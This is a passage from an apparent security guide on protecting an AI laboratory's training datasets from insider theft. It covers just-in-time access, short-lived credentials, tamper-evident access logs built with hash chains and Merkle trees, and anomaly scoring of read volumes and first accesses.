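The opposite mistake is to keep a permission just because someone has used it. If one of the 35 active users has been copying the expert-written set for months, the copying will count in the review as a reason to keep the permission. Google Cloud can record even a check for a permission as use of it.

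Owners can correct some of these errors, since they know about the January job and may know that a colleague's project ended in the spring. The January job doesn't need standing access either, so its owner can schedule a one-day grant each year.

### Just-in-time access for people

After the review, 40 staff have a plausible reason to read the expert-written set, but few of them need it on any given day. In June 2024, Google described how it protects the systems that run its products, including an arrangement called access on demand, in which staff are "eligible" for a role instead of being permanent members. An eligible person has none of the role's permissions but can request them, and a grant typically lasts less than a day.

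At the laboratory, the process could work like this:

1. An engineer asks to read the expert-written set for four hours. The system accepts the request because she is one of the 40 eligible people.
2. She gives a reason that someone could later check, such as "correct the units in 200 chemistry examples", and links to the task in the project tracker.
3. Software confirms that she is still on the project, that the task is open and that she is using a company laptop. For a dataset this sensitive, a second person also approves the request.
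4. The system gives her read access to the set, without permission to change it, and records when the grant starts and ends.
5. After four hours the system removes her access automatically. It also ends her open sessions and cancels any access tokens or signed links she created, because these could otherwise outlast the grant.
6. If the approval system is down during an emergency, she can use a separate route that alerts the security team at once and records everything she does.

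The stated reason for an access request is useful even if the software can't judge whether it is true, because an investigator can compare it with the log. If an engineer asked for access to correct 200 examples and then read all 40 gigabytes, the investigator would have grounds to question them.

Without the emergency route, a failure in the approval system could stop the laboratory from repairing that system. Google keeps keys for such lockouts offline, on tamper-resistant hardware, and logs the whole session when someone uses one.

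OpenAI has built a similar system, AccessManager, for its research infrastructure. The company's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that access to sensitive resources expires unless someone renews it, and that access to storage holding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) requires approval from more than one person. OpenAI also added GPT-4 to the system to suggest suitable roles, so that people who don't know which permissions they need are less likely to ask for too many.

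### What access-hours measure

One way to measure the effect of just-in-time access is to count access-hours, the hours each person can read a dataset, added up across everyone. Before the changes, 120 staff had constant access to the expert-written set, which comes to 120 × 720, or 86,400 access-hours in a 30-day month. If staff now make 30 requests a month and each grant lasts four hours, the total falls to 120, a 720-fold reduction.

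An outsider who steals a random employee's session at a random moment is now 720 times less likely to gain access to the dataset. This figure means less if the attacker can wait, because malware on an engineer's laptop could stay there for weeks until she is next granted access, or use her account to request it.

Access-hours also don't measure theft during a grant. A four-hour grant is long enough to copy the whole dataset about 45 times. Cutting the grant to one hour would reduce total access-hours by another three-quarters but would barely hinder a dishonest engineer.

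These figures also don't account for theft by someone who is entitled to request access. Linwei Ding, for example, could probably have made a plausible request for much of what he took. The permission review cut the number of staff who could obtain the set with a believable request from 120 to 40. This threefold reduction is a better measure of protection against malicious insiders than the 720-fold reduction.

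The calculation also leaves out software accounts. One backup account with standing access to the set adds 720 access-hours a month, six times the total for all staff. A laboratory that reports only the figure for people could overlook most of its remaining exposure.

### Short-lived credentials for pipelines

A pipeline that runs at 3 a.m. can't wait for someone to approve its access, but the access it needs, unlike a person's, is known in advance. People can approve the code and its permissions once, during the working day, and software can then issue a new credential each time the job runs.

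Suppose the laboratory starts a six-day late-stage training run. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, confirms that the code matches a version that colleagues have reviewed and that this kind of job may use the expert-written set. A token service then issues an access token for that job alone. The token allows the job to read the tokenised expert-written set, works only from inside the training cluster, and expires after an hour. Before the hour is up, the job requests another token, and the service checks that the job is still running, so renewals stop when it finishes or crashes.

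A short-lived token replaces the long-lived key in a configuration file. An expired token found in an old log file is useless to a thief, and a thief with a live token has less than an hour to use it and must do so from inside the cluster. If a cleaning job for the expert-written set runs for two hours on each of four days a month, granting access only during those runs reduces the job's access from 720 hours a month to about eight.

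The restrictions on dataset and location are just as important as the expiry time. A token that opens every bucket from anywhere is dangerous even if it expires in an hour. Giving a new job the cloud provider's default account, as in the Vertex AI demonstration, creates the same problem of overly broad access. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organisations have highly over-privileged roles that AWS's AI services can assume, though Tenable sells software to find such roles.

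Short-lived tokens also have weaknesses. Malware inside a running job can keep getting new ones until the job ends. The token service is an attractive target because it can create credentials for every pipeline. The laboratory therefore has to strictly limit which people and programs can request tokens on behalf of a service account. Google Cloud's recommender flags roles that let a service account from another project request these tokens, so reviewing those roles is a reasonable place to start.

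The check on the code stops researchers from passing off a copying program as a training job. Google has a strict version of this check, called Binary Authorization for Borg (Borg is its system for running jobs on large groups of machines). It requires a colleague to review the code and an automated system to build the software in a way that others can verify. Google acknowledges that this may slow early development of new systems and experiments that use no sensitive data, so some work runs without it.

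The case for short-lived pipeline credentials rests more on reasoning and expert advice than on measurement. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on non-human identities, recommends narrow permissions, short lifetimes and explicit revocation for software that connects to AI services, but its guidance doesn't include a test of the results. The reasoning is fairly strong, because an expired key no longer grants access. How many thefts expiry prevents depends on how often attackers use old keys instead of live ones, which can't be determined from the public cases.

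Some pipelines can't easily stop using fixed keys, for example because a publisher's software for delivering licensed data accepts nothing else. The laboratory can limit such a key to writing to a single delivery bucket, with no read access, and have its own software move the files elsewhere. Someone who steals the key can still add unwanted files but can't use it to copy the collection.

### Google's Zero Touch Prod

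Google has published unusually detailed accounts of removing engineers' direct access to production, the live systems that serve its users. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) presents the rule behind the project, which is that every change in production must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an emergency mechanism that leaves an audit trail.

Czapiński and Wolafka, who worked at Google, were mainly concerned about outages, which an engineer might cause by typing the wrong cluster name, pasting a command into the wrong window or running a faulty script. They illustrated how the danger grows with the number of people who have access. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, a team of 14 has less than a 1.4% chance of causing at least one. With 1,400 engineers across 100 services, the chance is above 75%. The 0.1% is an assumption,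 but the same arithmetic applies to the risk that an engineer is dishonest or has a laptop stolen.

Google's engineers originally got access through permanent group membership. The company later put "safe proxies" between them and the systems they managed. Google's book chapter on the method gives the example of an engineer asking to stop a running job. The proxy logs the request, checks that the engineer belongs to the right group, waits for approval if the command is sensitive, runs the command and returns the result, so the engineer never connects directly to the machine.

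Google's proxies can also protect user data by limiting the scope and rate of queries, which makes bulk collection harder. Similarly, a laboratory could build a viewer that displays expert-written examples one page at a time without giving access to the underlying files. Someone could still photograph the screen, but copying all 40 gigabytes that way would be impractical.

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Its engineers set criteria, applied them to a sample of Google's post-outage reports, and extrapolated to the rest. The estimate relies on the project's own developers judging what would have happened, and it covers outages rather than theft. Czapiński and Wolafka also reported that avoiding outages saved significantly more than the system cost to adopt, which may help a security team justify the expense.

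By 2024, most Google staff had no direct command-line access to production machines. Google described access grants for its most sensitive roles as "exceedingly rare" and reviewed each one afterwards, partly to find ways to make the next one unnecessary. This is good evidence that a very large company can work this way, but weaker evidence that this prevents insider theft, since Google doesn't report how many attempts the system stopped or missed. Ding copied his files in 2022 and 2023, after Google had publicly presented Zero Touch Prod, but the project covered production systems, and he took documents that he could probably open from his work laptop.

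A smaller organisation would also notice the drawbacks more. Google's chapter lists extra maintenance, mistakes in the proxy's rules, the risk of an attacker taking over a central machine, and resistance from engineers who would rather connect directly. The laboratory could start with one proxy for the expert-written set and leave access to the web corpus unchanged.

### How just-in-time access goes wrong

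The easiest way to weaken the system is to approve every request. If the software accepts any text as a reason, people soon learn to enter a stock answer such as "debugging". Automatic approval still has some value because access expires and each request leaves a record, so it may be good enough for the web corpus. But if it also covered the expert-written set, anyone who took over an eligible account could open that data in seconds.

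Grants also tend to get longer. An engineer who has to renew her access every four hours will ask for a day, then a week, and an administrator tired of the requests may agree. If the laboratory's 30 monthly grants each lasted 30 days, they would total 21,600 access-hours, a fourfold reduction instead of a 720-fold one. A maximum length enforced by software is more dependable than a policy of keeping grants short.

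Emergency access can become routine when the ordinary route is slow. Someone who has waited two hours for an approver while a training run sits idle may use the emergency route next time. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how often people use emergency procedures for things that aren't emergencies. A high number may mean that staff are careless or that the normal process doesn't work. *The Path to Zero Touch Production*, a talk for security practitioners, says that engineers often end up working directly in production every day, even at companies with strong security programmes.

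Delays in granting access waste time and can also weaken security. A researcher who expects to wait for her next access grant has a reason to copy the files to her own bucket while she can. The official dataset would then have excellent access-hour figures despite the existence of an unprotected copy. The laboratory should measure how long people wait for access and include the personal storage of recent grant holders in its searches for stray copies.

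### Researchers' need to explore

Researchers have a reasonable objection to these restrictions. They often browse data without knowing what they will find, and noticing an odd example while looking for something else can lead to a useful discovery. Browsing is hard to justify on a request form. If researchers must fill one out each time, they will look at the data less and may miss errors in it.

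According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, some staff found OpenAI's tighter restrictions almost impossible to work with. One person familiar with the policies described having "everything or nothing". OpenAI has since refined its approach. This anonymous comment is about a wider set of secrecy rules, so it doesn't measure how much just-in-time access hinders work, but it suggests that offering only full access or none is a likely mistake.

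AWS's guidance allows teams to start a project with broad permissions to encourage innovation, as long as they narrow them later. This is sensible when a development environment contains only test data. Experiments at AI laboratories often use the real data, however, so broad permissions in development can expose the company's most valuable files.

The laboratory can set different rules for its three datasets. Researchers can keep standing read access to the web corpus, since it is the least sensitive and they probably browse it the most. For the licensed data, a grant of a day or even a week may be reasonable if the publishers' contracts allow it. The expert-written set should have the strictest rules, but the 40 eligible researchers could have standing access to a small sample through the viewer and request the full set only when they need it. "Exploring the biology examples for the new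 evaluation" should be an acceptable reason for a request.

A patient insider could copy the sample a page at a time. The laboratory can reduce the damage by choosing ordinary examples and leaving out the instructions given to the experts. If researchers find the sample too limited, they will say so and request the full set more often. The laboratory can then enlarge the sample or lengthen the grants for that team, which is much easier than taking back permanent access from 120 people.

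## Keeping access logs that nobody can alter

An engineer who asks for four hours of access to correct 200 examples may use it to copy the whole expert-written set. The laboratory can find out afterwards only if it logged every read and nobody has altered the log since. The major cloud providers generally don't log file reads by default, and the people best able to edit a log are often the administrators whose activity it covers.

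### What to record for each read

| Field | Example | What an investigator can work out from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Role `expert-data-reader`, session `engineer-217` | Who or what read the file |
| Dataset | Expert-written set, cleaned copy | How sensitive the data was |
| Object | `chemistry/00412.json` | Whether the file had anything to do with the task |
| Bytes | 200,000 | Whether the reader took the whole file |
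| Time | 14:02:31 UTC, 3 November 2026 | Whether a grant was active |
| Source | Company laptop 381 and its network address | Whether the request came from an expected machine |
| Destination, if known | Not known | Where the copy went |
| Job or request | Access request 5519 | Why the read took place |

The destination is usually the hardest field to fill in. A storage service sends the file to whichever machine requested it and has no record of what happens next. It can log where a copy went only when someone uses the service itself to copy a file from one bucket to another. To learn whether the engineer later uploaded the file to a personal account, the laboratory also needs records from her laptop or the network.

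Logs can also omit the address a request came from. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, the caller's address appears only as "private" when one Google service calls another over Google's internal network, and only as "gce-internal-ip" for some virtual machines. The laboratory would then need its own scheduler's records to work out which machine made the request.

The NSA and its partners advise organisations to log the path data takes through an AI system. The laboratory can use that record to list the cleaned, tokenised and backup copies of each dataset, and log reads of every copy.

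The resulting log is long and repetitive. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system for investigating intrusions. In its example, an attacker who lists a bucket and takes two files can produce eight or more records. The system groups records that share a network address, access key, identity and bucket, so an investigator can look at one visit instead of eight events. It closes a group after 15 minutes without activity. The laboratory should still keep the original records, because a summary may leave out an important file.

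### What the cloud providers log by default

Cloud providers keep one log of administrative changes, such as creating a bucket or changing somebody's permissions, and another of data access, which covers reading and writing files. An engineer who copies the expert-written set with permissions she already has makes no administrative change, so only the data access log would show the copying.

| Provider | On by default | Logging of file reads | Cost of logging reads |
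| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | Administrative events, with a free 90-day history | Off | $0.10 per 100,000 events, plus storage |
| Google Cloud | Administrative activity, which customers can't switch off | Off, except for the BigQuery database service | Possible charges for the extra log volume |
| Microsoft Azure | Administrative activity | Not stored until an administrator creates a "diagnostic setting" | Depends on where the customer sends the logs |

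AWS's *Log data events for S3 buckets with sensitive data* recommends turning on read logging for any bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* explains that the logged reads still don't appear on the event history page of CloudTrail, AWS's logging service. An administrator might look there first for signs of a theft, but would find no file reads whether or not one had happened.

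The cost of logging depends much more on the number of requests than on the amount of data. If the laboratory stores its web corpus as 600,000 files of 100 megabytes and the cleaning program fetches each file in one request, logging a full pass costs 60 cents at the price AWS listed in mid-2026. If the laboratory instead stored every web page as its own 10-kilobyte file, a pass would involve 6 billion requests and cost $6,000 to log. That log would take up almost 9 terabytes before compression, assuming 1,470 bytes per record, which AWS's *Amazon Security Lake* gives as an average for administrative events.

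Recording one read of every file in the expert-written set would cost 20 cents if the set had 200,000 files. A laboratory worried about its bill can use AWS's filters to log reads of the expert-written and licensed data first. AWS also sells five-minute summaries of file activity for a further $0.03 per 100,000 events, but these don't replace the full log.

Microsoft charges Azure customers to export logs of storage reads, whether the logs go to Azure's own storage, its event-streaming service or a partner's product. Administrators should check the current terms, because Microsoft extended export charges to most remaining types of log in May 2026.

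### Tracing a role or a link to a person

Even a complete log may not show which person took an action. On AWS, an engineer commonly logs in as herself and then "assumes" a role, which gives her temporary credentials with the role's permissions. Later entries show the role, which dozens of colleagues may also use.

Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike faced this problem when they built software to find suspicious events in AWS logs. In *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues (2026) write that identifying the account responsible for an event "is not simple". Their software looked for the earlier event in which someone assumed the role, and used access keys and session names to connect it with later activity. When it couldn't find the original account, it used the identifier in the log entry instead.

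A session name is a label on a set of temporary credentials, and it appears in the entries those credentials produce. For a person, the label can be a staff number. For a pipeline, it can be a job number, which the laboratory can trace in three steps:

1. The access log shows that role `late-stage-training`, session `job-48213`, read a file at 03:14.
2. The token service's records show that it issued those credentials to job 48213 at 03:00.
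3. The scheduler's records show which researcher submitted job 48213, which version of the code it ran and who had reviewed that code.

The token service should set the session name itself. If people can choose their own, they may carelessly enter "test" or dishonestly enter a colleague's staff number. The grouping method in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* likewise uses only fields that the cloud provider fills in.

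An action is harder to trace to a person when it passes through more accounts. A researcher might start an AI agent, which submits a data-cleaning job, which runs under a third account. *CUSTOS* (2026), a paper on collecting evidence from cloud systems, warns that a series of service accounts can obscure who started an action. Each program therefore has to pass the original request number to the next one.

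Signed links, such as the one in the Microsoft case, are hard to trace to a person because they work for anyone who has them. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* says that shared keys and SAS tokens "provide no means of auditing individual identities". Azure does log a hash of the token's signature. If the laboratory issues all its links through one tool, the tool can save each hash with the intended recipient's name, and an investigator can later look up a hash from the log. This shows who was meant to receive the link, but someone else may have used it.

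Microsoft recommends that people use their own accounts and that organisations disable shared keys and SAS tokens. If an organisation still needs SAS links, Microsoft prefers the type secured with a logged-in identity's credentials rather than the storage account's master key.

Even a perfect access log may identify only the account that was used, not the person using it. *CUSTOS* points out that requests made with a stolen service credential look like legitimate automation. Before accusing the engineer whose ID appears in the log, the laboratory should check whether the requests came from her laptop and whether she was working at the time.

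### A hash chain with three entries

The hashes that reveal an altered training file can also reveal an altered log. In a hash chain, software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

`hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n−1, entry n)`

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the first entry uses a fixed starting value. The table below uses made-up four-character codes, since real SHA-256 hashes are 64 characters long.

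| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after tampering | Recalculated hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Engineer A reads 20 files | 7c1e | Engineer A reads 20 files | 7c1e |
| 2 | Engineer B reads 200,000 files | b49a | Engineer B reads 200 files | 03d7 |
| 3 | Cleaning job reads 500 files | e25f | Cleaning job reads 500 files | 91ac |

Suppose engineer B has copied the expert-written set and removes three zeros from entry 2. The altered text hashes to 03d7, which doesn't match the stored hash, b49a. If she replaces b49a with 03d7, entry 3 no longer matches, because its stored hash was computed from b49a. She can fix that by replacing entry 3's hash, e25f, with 91ac. The chain is then consistent, and a colleague who examined only the log would find nothing wrong.

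The remedy is to keep the latest hash somewhere engineer B can't reach. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) describes this value as a summary of the entire log, because any change to an earlier entry changes it. An auditor who had saved e25f would see that the log now ends in 91ac.

*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genome design, reports this weakness in its own log. The same administrator controls the log and the program that verifies it, so the chain can reveal accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a complete rewrite by the administrator. The paper also notes that anyone can remove entries from the end of a chain without breaking it. If engineer B deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, so an auditor needs to save the number of entries along with the latest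 hash.

Someone who controls the log can rewrite new entries until the laboratory next saves these values, which gives them up to an hour if it saves hourly.

An older design, from *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998), protects entries on a machine that can't report so often. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. Reversing a hash function is impractical, so an intruder who takes over after entry 500 can't recover the keys needed to forge the first 500. A trusted computer that holds the first key can calculate all the others and check the log.

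Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to the trusted computer doesn't need their method, because it can send each log entry there immediately. Cloud storage logs can usually be sent this way. The method is more useful for a machine that is often offline, such as a laptop holding approved samples of the data.

### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

Checking a single entry in a very large log is slow with a hash chain. Crosby and Wallach calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that a proof for one event among 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a classic hash chain. Their own system, which uses a Merkle tree, needed 3 kilobytes. In a Merkle tree, software hashes entries in pairs, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, covers every entry.

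RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, gives an example with seven entries. Its tree has this structure, with each label standing for a hash that covers those entries:

```
                root
              /      \
          1–4          5–7
         /   \        /   \
      1–2     3–4  5–6     7
      / \     / \  / \
     1   2   3   4 5   6
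```

To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the log's operator supplies the entry and only three hashes, which cover entry 3, entries 1–2 and entries 5–7. The verifier hashes entry 4, combines the result with the hash for 3 to get the hash for 3–4, combines that with the hash for 1–2 to get the hash for 1–4, and combines that with the hash for 5–7 to get the root. If the result matches a root saved earlier, entry 4 is present and unchanged.

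Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a million entries require about 20 hashes and 80 million require about 27.

The same tree can show that a log has only grown. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday, so its root was the hash for entries 1–4. To check that nobody has altered those entries, an auditor combines yesterday's root with the hash for entries 5–7 and compares the result with today's root. The auditor needs only one extra hash here, but other log sizes need a few more.

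A hash chain is probably enough for the laboratory to check its own log, because its auditors can reread every entry. A Merkle tree is more useful when an outsider needs proof. For example, a publisher could confirm that the log still contains a particular read of its licensed data without seeing the other entries.

Speed shouldn't be an obstacle. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. At that rate, the 600,000 entries from a pass over the web corpus would take about six minutes. Research on faster methods continues, for example in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025).

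A laboratory on AWS may not need to build any of this, because CloudTrail can check the integrity of its logs using digests (hashes). *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) objects that customers still have to trust AWS to operate the log honestly, which doesn't work if AWS is a party to a dispute. That objection is fair in general but minor for a laboratory worried mainly about its own staff.

### Write-once storage and a separate account

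A hash chain can reveal that someone has deleted the log, but it can't restore it. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out that no cryptographic method prevents deletion, and suggested write-once discs or a paper printout. Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker through a Californian laboratory's computers in the 1980s, had attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

The cloud equivalent is write-once storage, in which software blocks anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. Microsoft's *Consider security recommendations for Blob storage* advises customers to keep business-critical data in this form. The disks are usually ordinary ones, so the protection depends on the storage software working correctly. A large cloud provider's customers can't enter its data centre and wipe the disks, but a laboratory's own administrators may be able to do that to a server kept on site.

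Some services also offer a weaker lock that selected administrators can remove. The laboratory should instead use a lock that nobody on its staff can shorten, after testing it for a few days on unimportant files.

Three years seems a reasonable period to keep access logs for the expert-written set, and the logs take up little space. In the cases described earlier, Linwei Ding's first uploads came to light about 19 months after he made them, and Microsoft's link stayed online for almost three years. AWS's free 90-day history would have been far too short for either case, and it doesn't include file reads.

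Locking logs for a fixed period also preserves any mistakes in them. If a badly configured program writes the text of each training example into the log, the laboratory will have a readable copy of its most valuable data that it can't delete for three years. Logs should contain file names and sizes, not file contents, and the laboratory should check a sample before it locks anything.

The laboratory should also store the logs in a separate cloud account. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends one central account for the logs from all the others, mainly so that analysts can search them in one place. The security benefit comes from having different administrators for the logs and the training data. The storage administrators manage the training data but can't change the log account. The security team manages that account and has no access to read the training data.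 An administrator who wanted to copy the expert-written set and erase the evidence would then need help from the other team.

Someone usually has authority over both accounts, and anyone who can close the log account may be able to destroy even locked files. The laboratory can keep the credentials for that top-level role offline and alert several people whenever anyone uses them.

### What an unaltered log can still miss

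None of these protections help if the system never recorded a read. Google Cloud doesn't generate audit logs for publicly accessible resources, partly to protect users' identities. If an engineer accidentally made the bucket with the expert-written set public, strangers could download all 40 gigabytes without leaving an entry in the audit log. The administrative log would still show the change that made the bucket public, so it's worth setting an alert for that event.

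Copies create similar gaps in the log. When a training job saves files on the cluster's local disks to avoid fetching them again, the storage service logs only the first read. An engineer with access to those disks could copy the files without contacting the storage service. The laboratory can either log access to the disks or have each job erase its local copies when it ends.

Whoever controls the source of a log can stop it or feed it false entries. Schneier and Kelsey state explicitly that nothing protects entries written after an attacker takes over the machine. A hash chain preserves an entry even if it was false when written. Read records in a cloud provider's log are harder to fake because the provider's own systems write them, but an administrator may still be able to switch the logging off. That attempt should appear in the administrative log, and if it is unexplained, the laboratory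 should treat it as a possible theft in progress.

Finally, a log doesn't prevent anything unless someone looks at it. Crosby and Wallach point out that if nobody examines a log, nobody can detect a change to it. The same applies to theft. According to Nandan and colleagues, organisations that use the cloud heavily commonly log millions of events a day, so people need software to score the activity and choose what they should read.

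### A routine for checking completeness

The laboratory can test for missing entries by creating some reads of its own and comparing the log with other records:

1. **Every day, plant a test read.** A program reads a harmless file from each dataset and notes the time, account and number of bytes. A matching entry must appear in the log archive within a fixed time, such as 30 minutes.
2. **Every day, check the chain.** Software on the security team's side recalculates the hashes and compares them with the last saved hash and entry count.
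3. **Every week, compare the list of buckets with the list of logging settings.** New buckets and forgotten copies are the likeliest to have no read logging.
4. **Every week, compare the bytes.** The total in the log should roughly match the storage provider's separate traffic figures and the jobs that the scheduler ran.
5. **Every month, trace 20 random entries.** Someone follows each one back to a person or a reviewed job, and to the reason for the read.

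The program that makes the test reads should choose files and times at random and use each ordinary route to the data in turn, including a person's temporary role, a pipeline's token and a signed link. Crosby and Wallach note that a dishonest log operator can safely tamper with any event they know nobody will check. If the test always uses the same account to open the same file at noon, an administrator could leave that file's logging on and switch off the rest.

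Comparing the bytes recorded in the access logs with the provider's traffic figures works best for one bucket at a time. Suppose the logs show that the cleaning job read the whole 40-gigabyte expert-written set twice in a week and staff read another 3 gigabytes, for a total of 83. If the provider's traffic figures show 123 gigabytes, the 40 missing from the logs are the size of one complete copy. In a total for all three datasets, a difference that small would be easy to dismiss as failed downloads and retries. Microsoft publishes a query that adds up the bytes read from each container in Azure's logs, which provides the logged side of the comparison.

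When a test read doesn't appear in the log, the laboratory should first check whether the log is late. If the entry is missing, any other read since the last successful test may be missing too. The security team can then use the scheduler's records, the access grants and the provider's traffic figures to reconstruct the reads from that period as well as possible.

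## Building a behavioural baseline for people and service accounts

Nearly all the entries in a complete access log describe ordinary work, and a behavioural baseline helps the security team find the few that deserve attention. To build one, the team has to decide what to measure, how much history to use, which other identities to compare each one with, and how large a difference must be before someone investigates it.

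### Choosing features and a history window

A feature is one measurable aspect of behaviour. These are the most useful ones for spotting theft of training data, with examples for an engineer at the laboratory:

| Feature | Her normal activity | A change worth noticing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume read | About 2 GB a day | 40 GB in one afternoon |
| Datasets touched | Web corpus | First read of the expert-written set |
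| Hours | 09:00 to 19:00 | Reads at 03:00 |
| Source machine | Her company laptop | A server she has never used |
| Destination | Buckets in the training project | A bucket in another organisation's account |
| Combination | Views expert samples on her laptop and runs web jobs on the cluster | A cluster job that reads the expert samples |

The last row is easy to overlook because she often uses the cluster and often reads the samples, though she has never done both together.

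Commercial tools measure some of these features. For its storage service, AWS tracks the user, location, type of request, bucket and number of requests, among other factors. The number of requests can understate how much data someone copied. If the laboratory packed the expert-written set into 100-megabyte files, someone could copy all of it with 400 requests, so the laboratory should also add up the bytes in its own log.

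Features such as the source machine aren't numbers, so software has to convert them. Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, a method developed at the bank Wells Fargo, use this formula:

`rarity = −ln((n + 1) / (N + K))`

Here n is the number of times the value has appeared in the identity's history, N is the total number of events and K is the number of distinct values. Suppose the engineer has made 200 reads from four machines, 150 of them from her laptop. Another read from the laptop has a rarity of 0.3, while a read from a new machine has a rarity of 5.3. Adding 1 to n stops a new value from having an infinite rarity.

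The same method also scores each source, such as a device or network address, over a short period. This matters if malware on one laptop reads a few files through each of five service accounts, because each account might look normal while the laptop's use of all five does not.

Different features need different amounts of history. Microsoft lists separate windows for Sentinel, its service for analysing security logs: 180 days for a user's first access to a resource, 90 for a new country, 30 for a new device and seven for a burst of similar operations. A long window suits first accesses, because a researcher who opens the licensed data once a quarter would look like a newcomer every time under a 30-day window. Activity volume changes with each project, so old figures soon stop being useful.

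The laboratory could use a 180-day window for datasets and destinations, and a 30-day window for volume. If a pipeline's runs last longer than a month, its volume window should cover at least one complete run.

### Scoring the tokenisation account

Suppose the laboratory hasn't finished splitting its shared accounts, and one tokenisation account can still read all three datasets. In one week it reads 440, 470, 490, 500, 520, 530 and 560 gigabytes a day. (Seven days keep the arithmetic short, but a real baseline needs more.)

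The median is 500 GB. The seven days differ from it by 60, 30, 10, 0, 20, 30 and 60 GB, and the median of those differences is 30 GB. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, and gives about 44.5 GB. The score for a new day is then:

`score = (volume − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)`

A day on which the account reads 1,200 GB scores 700 ÷ 44.5, or about 15.7. This is well above 3, the threshold teams often start with when choosing which days to review.

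The median and MAD are called robust statistics because a few extreme days barely affect them. If the 1,200 GB day had replaced the 560 GB day in the week's history, the median and MAD would be the same and it would still score 15.7. With the mean and standard deviation, it would score only 2.3 because it would inflate both figures.

A job that reads exactly the same amount every day has a MAD of zero, which makes the formula divide by zero. Ghantasala and colleagues add a small constant to prevent this. The laboratory could instead set a minimum spread, such as 1% of the median, so that one extra file doesn't produce an enormous score.

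Suppose a thief uses the account to read an extra 10 GB of expert-written data each day, which gets them the whole 40 GB set in four days. On an otherwise typical day, the score is about 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 wouldn't help, because about two in five innocent days would exceed it.

Adding up the days doesn't help much either. Over four days the thief takes 40 GB, but if the days are independent, the account's four-day total normally varies by about 89 GB, so the combined score is about 0.45.

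### First reads and new destinations

The same theft is obvious from the list of datasets the account has read. If it has read only the web corpus for the past 180 days, its first read of the expert-written set is new, whether it takes one file or 10 GB. A new destination is just as informative, because an account that has only ever written to the bucket for tokenised text has little reason to send anything elsewhere.

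Since 2018, Google has used a system called Facade that scores each access by how likely the person is to use that resource. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Facade* that measures of volume catch only blatant thefts, after the fact, and miss an insider who wants a single valuable document.

A first read soon stops looking unusual. Facade describes a resource by the people who have used it, so each repeat visit makes the next one look more normal. The CrowdStrike system for AWS logs has a similar weakness. Nandan and colleagues report that it missed a manual deletion of a storage bucket because the same account had recently taken several similar actions on that bucket. The laboratory should therefore keep an alert about a first read open until someone has resolved it, even if the score returns to normal the next day.

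Copies can also cause errors in a detector that relies on access history. Facade's developers drop the first access to any new resource from their data because there is no earlier access to compare it with. If a thief first copies the expert-written set to a new bucket, the software may treat the bucket as an unknown resource. The laboratory can label each copy with the name of the original dataset and use that name in the baseline.

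A first-read alert won't flag an extra copy made by an account that already reads the dataset for its work. The expert-written set's tokenisation account will be in this position once the laboratory creates it. Read volume becomes useful again for that account, because an extra copy would double its usual 40 GB. For accounts that read several datasets, measuring volume separately for each one makes an extra copy similarly easy to detect.

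### Comparing an identity with its peers

An engineer who has read 20 GB of expert-written data every week for a year will score near zero against her own history, but she may score much higher against her colleagues' history. If their median is 1 GB a week, with a scaled MAD of 0.5 GB, her peer score is 38.

Ghantasala and colleagues apply the same median formula to a peer group, such as everyone in the same role. Facade defines peers more broadly, including people who attend the same meetings, review each other's code, or share a manager or cost centre. Small meetings count for more than large ones. The broader definition can capture working relationships that an organisation chart misses, such as an infrastructure engineer who spends most of her time with the chemistry experts.

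A laboratory with 400 staff may need to merge similar teams until each peer group has about ten members, because a median from three people is a poor guide to normal behaviour. Service accounts can have peers too, such as other jobs at the same stage of the pipeline or earlier runs of the same job.

Some people will always differ from their colleagues for good reasons. For example, someone who audits all the licensed data will read far more of it than anyone else on her team. Her manager can confirm this once, and the laboratory can then compare her activity with her own history and the audit schedule.

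### Robust statistics, isolation forests and graph models

| Model family | What it compares | Output | Where it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust statistics | One measurement with its usual range | Distance from the median, in scaled MADs | Volumes and counts, especially for regular jobs |
| Isolation forest | Many features at once | A number between 0 and 1; high means unusual | People whose behaviour varies in several ways |
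| Graph model | An identity's links to resources | A plausibility score; in CrowdStrike's system, low means unusual | Organisations with many users and resources |

An isolation forest is a collection of random decision trees. Each tree picks a feature at random, such as hour of access, and splits the data at a random value. It repeats this until each item stands alone. An unusual day tends to separate from the others after only a few splits. The score is:

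`score = 2^(−average number of splits / c)`

The value c is the typical number of splits for a given sample size, about 10.2 for a sample of 256 days. A day that takes an average of four splits to isolate scores 0.76, while one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

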